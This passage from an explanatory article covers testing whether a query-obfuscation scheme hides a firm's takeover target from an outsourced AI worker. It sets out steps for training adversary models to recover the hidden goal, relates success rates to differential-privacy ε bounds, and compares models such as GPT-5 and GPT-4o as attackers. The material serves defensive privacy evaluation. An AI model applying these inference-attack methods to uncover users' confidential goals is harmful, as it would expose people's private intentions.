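A rate of 0% suggests that the cover story misled the cloud model. An adversary that knows the method wouldn't believe the story. It could rule out communication networks immediately, and it could run the rewriting program on its own tasks to learn which cover stories go with which kinds of task. *Ask Without Telling* reports no test with such an adversary.

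With a fixed list of goals, a success rate of zero would also be evidence of a leak, because the adversary could use the stream to rule out whichever goal it guessed. For K goals, the ε bound therefore also sets a minimum success rate of 1/(1 + (K − 1)·e^ε). With ten goals and ε = 1, that minimum is 3.9%.

### How to run a sound test

For the takeover firm, a test that avoids these problems has the following steps:

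1. Draw the target at random from the full list for each trial, with equal probabilities, so that the success rate converts to ε.
2. Run the whole job, including retries, follow-up questions and the decision to stop. If one worker will receive several jobs about the same target, run them all as one trial.
3. Tell the adversary the full method, and withhold only the target and the outcomes of the random choices.
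4. Train the adversary on streams from the scheme itself. The firm can produce as many as it likes by running its program for every company on the list.
5. Ask the same adversary to guess without any stream, as a baseline.
6. Count the successes on new streams that played no part in the training or in the choice of adversary.
7. Repeat the test with beliefs that a real worker might hold, such as a rumour that leaves only two companies.

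A test that skips the second or fourth step can miss most of a leak. In the earlier tests on noisy text and figures, one attacker needed all 16 business questions to find the profit margin, and another had to train on noised reviews to recognise their authors.

The baseline matters most when the adversary can guess freely. A model told that its client is a hospital group could list plausible research questions without seeing any searches, and a lenient judge might accept some of them. The rumour matters because the conversion to ε assumes that all goals are equally likely, while the harm depends on what the worker already believes.

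The firm can also check how strong its adversary is by testing it on a scheme where the best possible success rate is known. In the job with 1,000 look-ups at ε = 0.1 each, the best possible guesser finds the target about 20% of the time. An adversary that finds it only 5% of the time is missing most of the evidence, so its failure on another scheme is weak evidence that the scheme hides its purpose.

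### Why a result may not hold against the next model

The results with Opus show how much more a stronger model can find in the same log. They also show that an agent trained against one adversary learns to avoid what that adversary detects, which may not include what another model would detect. Retraining the attacker in every round, as Yao and colleagues do, reduces this problem, but the attacker is still a small model with limited knowledge of the subject.

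A newer model isn't always a better adversary. In the browsing study, GPT-5 scored 0.71 for recovering the user's goal, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.77. The firm should therefore try several models and methods and judge the scheme by the most successful one, after confirming its result on new streams. A proven bound doesn't need to be retested as models change, because the post-processing rule means it holds whatever model or method the adversary uses.

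### Why tests find less leakage than the bounds allow

Tests usually find far less leakage than a proof allows. For the 1,000 look-ups at ε = 0.1 each, the upper bound on total ε is 100 under basic composition and 27 under advanced composition. The best guesser's 20% success rate corresponds to an ε of only 3.2.

In this case the adversary is the best possible, so the gap comes from the improbable streams and better-informed workers that the bounds must also cover. When the best possible adversary isn't known, the gap may also come from a weak attack, and a test alone can't distinguish these causes.

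Some bounds have no gap. With randomized response, the adversary guesses as well as ε allows, so the 17% success rate for 100 companies at ε = 3 converts back to an ε of exactly 3.

The low attack rates for MosaicLeaks, GTKA and the rewritten tasks come from methods with no proven ε, so they are not evidence that proven bounds are too pessimistic. When a scheme has a proven ε, the proof and the test together give a range for the smallest ε it satisfies. For example, if the proof gives ε = 3 and the test shows at least 1.35, the smallest ε is between 1.35 and 3. A better adversary or a tighter proof can narrow this range.
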